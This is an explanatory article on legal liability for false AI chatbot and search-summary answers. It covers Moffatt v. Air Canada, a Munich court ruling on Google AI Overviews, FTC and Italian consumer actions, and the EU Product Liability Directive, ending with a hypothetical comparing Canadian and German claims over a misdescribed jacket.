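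In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. He wrote that a claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they suffered a loss as a result. The claimant must show that each point is more likely than not.

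Air Canada owed the customer a duty of care because of their relationship, and the chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own web page. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and said that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Accounts of the case often attribute that claim to the airline itself. Rivers wrote that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

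Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the other page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. He accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

The airline produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers used the fare of about CA$380 each way that an employee had given Moffatt by phone. He awarded CA$650.88 for the difference in fares, CA$36.14 in interest and CA$125 in fees, for a total of CA$812.02. Two arithmetic errors seem to have cost Moffatt CA$20. The tickets add up to CA$1,640.36, not the CA$1,630.36 Rivers gave, and the discounted outbound flight with tax and charges comes to CA$464.23, not CA$474.23.

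The decision is weak as precedent. The tribunal's rulings don't bind courts or its own members in later cases. Rivers decided this one on written submissions, and Air Canada lost partly because it relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its contract with passengers, without supplying them. A better-prepared company might produce its terms, or a prominent warning beside the chat window, and argue that the customer's reliance was unreasonable.

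It is also unclear whether the case involved generative AI. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot answered Moffatt more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It may well have been an older system with scripted replies. The tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a hallucination, because it depends on whose website the words appeared on.

The customer who spent an hour coaxing an 80% discount out of a British shop's chatbot would find it harder to prove reasonable reliance. Customers who cancelled Cursor over its invented device limit could probably show reliance, but most would struggle to show a loss.

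### AI search summaries in German courts

A false answer can also harm someone who never used the product. On 20 January 2026, two Munich publishing companies found that searching Google for one of their names plus the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview linking them to fraud and subscription traps. Google's autocomplete suggested this search to people who typed the name. The publishers said the software had mixed them up with other companies.

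The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. On 24 February it asked for more information. Between those dates, the publishers found another overview with similar claims.

On 28 May Munich's regional court granted most of what the two companies wanted. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), bars Google from repeating eight claims about one company and seven about the other in such overviews, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that it merely displays other people's information automatically, and so should be liable only if it fails to act after someone reports an obvious violation. It also argued that the text had since changed through machine learning and that there was no risk of repetition.

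According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), a German court held that an AI Overview rewrites search results "in its own words and according to its own structure". The overview in this case also made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. The judges therefore treated the text as Google's own statement and rejected the argument that readers could check the links.

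The difference matters because overviews often make claims that their sources don't support. Under Google's rule, Google has no duty to act until the publishers find and report the false statement, while the court's rule makes Google responsible from the first time the statement appears. Most unsupported claims are probably harmless, such as a doubtful film date, but the Munich court's reasoning would make Google directly responsible for any that defamed somebody.

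The Munich court's reasoning may not survive an appeal. Google plans to appeal and describes the case as one of "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026). In early June a Berlin court, in a different context, took the opposite view that overviews are another form of search result, for which Google has only limited liability. The Munich case concerned the publishers' reputation, so it doesn't settle whether a reader who lost money because of a false overview could claim it back from Google.

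### Consumer authorities

Moffatt waited 15 months after the flight for CA$812.02, and many people would give up on a smaller sum. Consumer authorities can act for all consumers, and usually don't have to find a customer who lost money.

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance, because the tool's training suited only academic writing. A final order in August 2025 barred the company from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The FTC objected to the advertised figure, so a company that publishes an accuracy figure for its assistant should have tested the assistant on the questions its customers ask.

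In June 2025, Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, opened a case against DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could hallucinate. The AGCM closed the case without finding a breach after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer and more immediate warnings. Leaving out a warning can therefore create a separate legal risk, even though warnings may do little to make users check outputs.

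Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. False information can break the law if it would probably lead an average consumer to make a different decision about a purchase. An invented returns policy could meet that test even if no customer had yet tried to return anything.

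The FTC and the AGCM both acted on what a company told, or failed to tell, all its customers. An authority is much less likely to pursue a single wrong answer about a jacket, so individual legal claims still matter.

### Injury and damage under EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, rewrites the EU's rules on compensation for harm from defective products. It covers products that companies first put on the market on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which excluded the day itself, until a correction in May 2026 changed it to "after 8 December". Some law firms still quote the old version.

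The start date is hard to apply to software that changes constantly. An assistant launched in 2025 stays under the old rules unless someone modifies it substantially. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger. A company that replaces the model every few months might argue that it had foreseen the change.

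Under the directive, software is a product, even if it runs in the cloud, and its developer counts as a manufacturer, as does a company that puts its own name on a product somebody else made. The injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Compensation covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself.

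Financial losses count only if they result from one of these harms. Wages that someone loses while recovering from an injury qualify, but the same sum lost through a chatbot's bad investment tip does not. The recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) leave such pure economic losses to other laws.

The exclusion follows from the definition of "defective" in product liability law. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so one that merely works badly isn't defective. Germany's justice ministry, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, likewise separates product liability from warranty claims about a product that breaks or doesn't work. Lawyers also often argue that, without such exclusions, a company that was not at fault would have to compensate everyone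 who lost money because of one wrong statement, which could be an almost unlimited number of people.

The European Commission proposed a companion law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Claims for lost money therefore still fall mostly under national law.

A wrong answer that injures someone may still fall outside the directive, because the recitals distinguish software from information. They treat an AI system as a product, but not the content of an e-book or a media file. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2021, under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a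 defective product.

A chatbot's false answer about a medicine resembles the horseradish column because it does harm only when someone acts on it. But software generated the answer when the user asked, and the cause may be a technical fault, such as a search that retrieved the wrong page. These differences seem a good reason to treat the answer as a product failure, at least when the claimant can identify a fault. This will remain uncertain until a court decides such a case.

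The EU also tries to prevent harm through its General Product Safety Regulation. Mondaq's *Navigating the Evolving Product Liability Landscape* explains that the regulation has applied to non-food consumer products since 13 December 2024. The regulation requires businesses to sell only safe products, taking account of warnings, foreseeable use and digital risks, and strengthens the rules on recalls. If a talking toy told children to swallow its battery, the maker would have to act even if no child had yet done so. It is less clear whether a chatbot on a website counts as a product under this regulation.

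### Which countries have adopted the directive

A directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026, and many were late. In June, only Hungary had finished, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists Hungary and Croatia as finished, 12 countries as under way, and 13, including France and Spain, as reporting no significant progress. That count appeared in November but probably dates from early October, because it doesn't list Germany as finished, and Germany published its act on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the government had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

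If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person generally can't use the directive directly against a company and has to rely on the older national law. The new national laws will also differ a little, even though the directive is meant to make them uniform. For example, Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have made it easier for claimants who face technical difficulties to have a court presume a defect.

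The UK is outside the directive, but post-Brexit arrangements require Northern Ireland to adopt it. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on treating software and AI as products. Its final report is due in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

### One wrong answer, two claims

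Suppose a store that sells in Canada and Germany launches an AI assistant in January 2027, and the assistant tells two customers that a water-resistant jacket is waterproof. A commuter in Vancouver pays CA$300 for it, gets wet, and can't get a refund because the jacket has been worn. A climber from Munich gets soaked on a mountain, develops severe hypothermia and misses two months of work.

| | Commuter | Climber |
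|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Negligent misrepresentation | Defective product, under Germany's new act |
| What went wrong | A false or misleading statement | Software less safe than people can expect |
| Carelessness by the store | Must prove it | No need to prove it |
| Reliance on the answer | Must have been reasonable | No separate test, but the climber's own fault can reduce the award |
| Harm that counts | Lost money | Injury, and the lost wages that follow from it |

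The commuter can prove the false statement with a saved copy of the chat and the product page. Carelessness should not be hard to show either if the tribunal follows Rivers, who inferred it largely from a contradiction that Air Canada couldn't justify. Damages may be harder to establish, because Rivers noted that they are usually the price paid minus the market value. If the jacket is worth CA$220, the commuter gets CA$80, but if it is worth the full CA$300 as a water-resistant jacket, the commuter gets nothing. The commuter would then have to argue that they would not have bought the jacket if they had been given a truthful answer, so the fair remedy is to return it for a refund. In Germany, a shopper might not need to prove carelessness, because EU sales law requires goods to match the seller's description.

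The climber can easily prove the injury, but must also show that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the hypothermia. The store would argue that its assistant merely gave information, like the newspaper. The climber's best answer would be to point to the search fault, which only the store's records can reveal. Once the climber has made the claim plausible, the court can order the store to disclose those records, and it must presume a defect if the store refuses. The German act also lets courts order disclosure from third parties such as software suppliers, but a supplier's refusal creates no such presumption, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

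Causation is likely to be harder to prove, as it was on Mount Shasta. The store could point to the weather forecast, the lack of spare clothing or the label inside the jacket. If the climber ignored the label, the court could reduce the compensation or refuse it. The store can't rely on a clause excluding liability, but the court would consider a clear warning when deciding how much safety people could expect.

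If the jacket were the store's own brand, the store would be its manufacturer, and the climber could also argue that the assistant's answer was part of how the store presented the jacket. Courts consider a product's presentation when they judge whether it is defective, so this argument would avoid the dispute over software and information.
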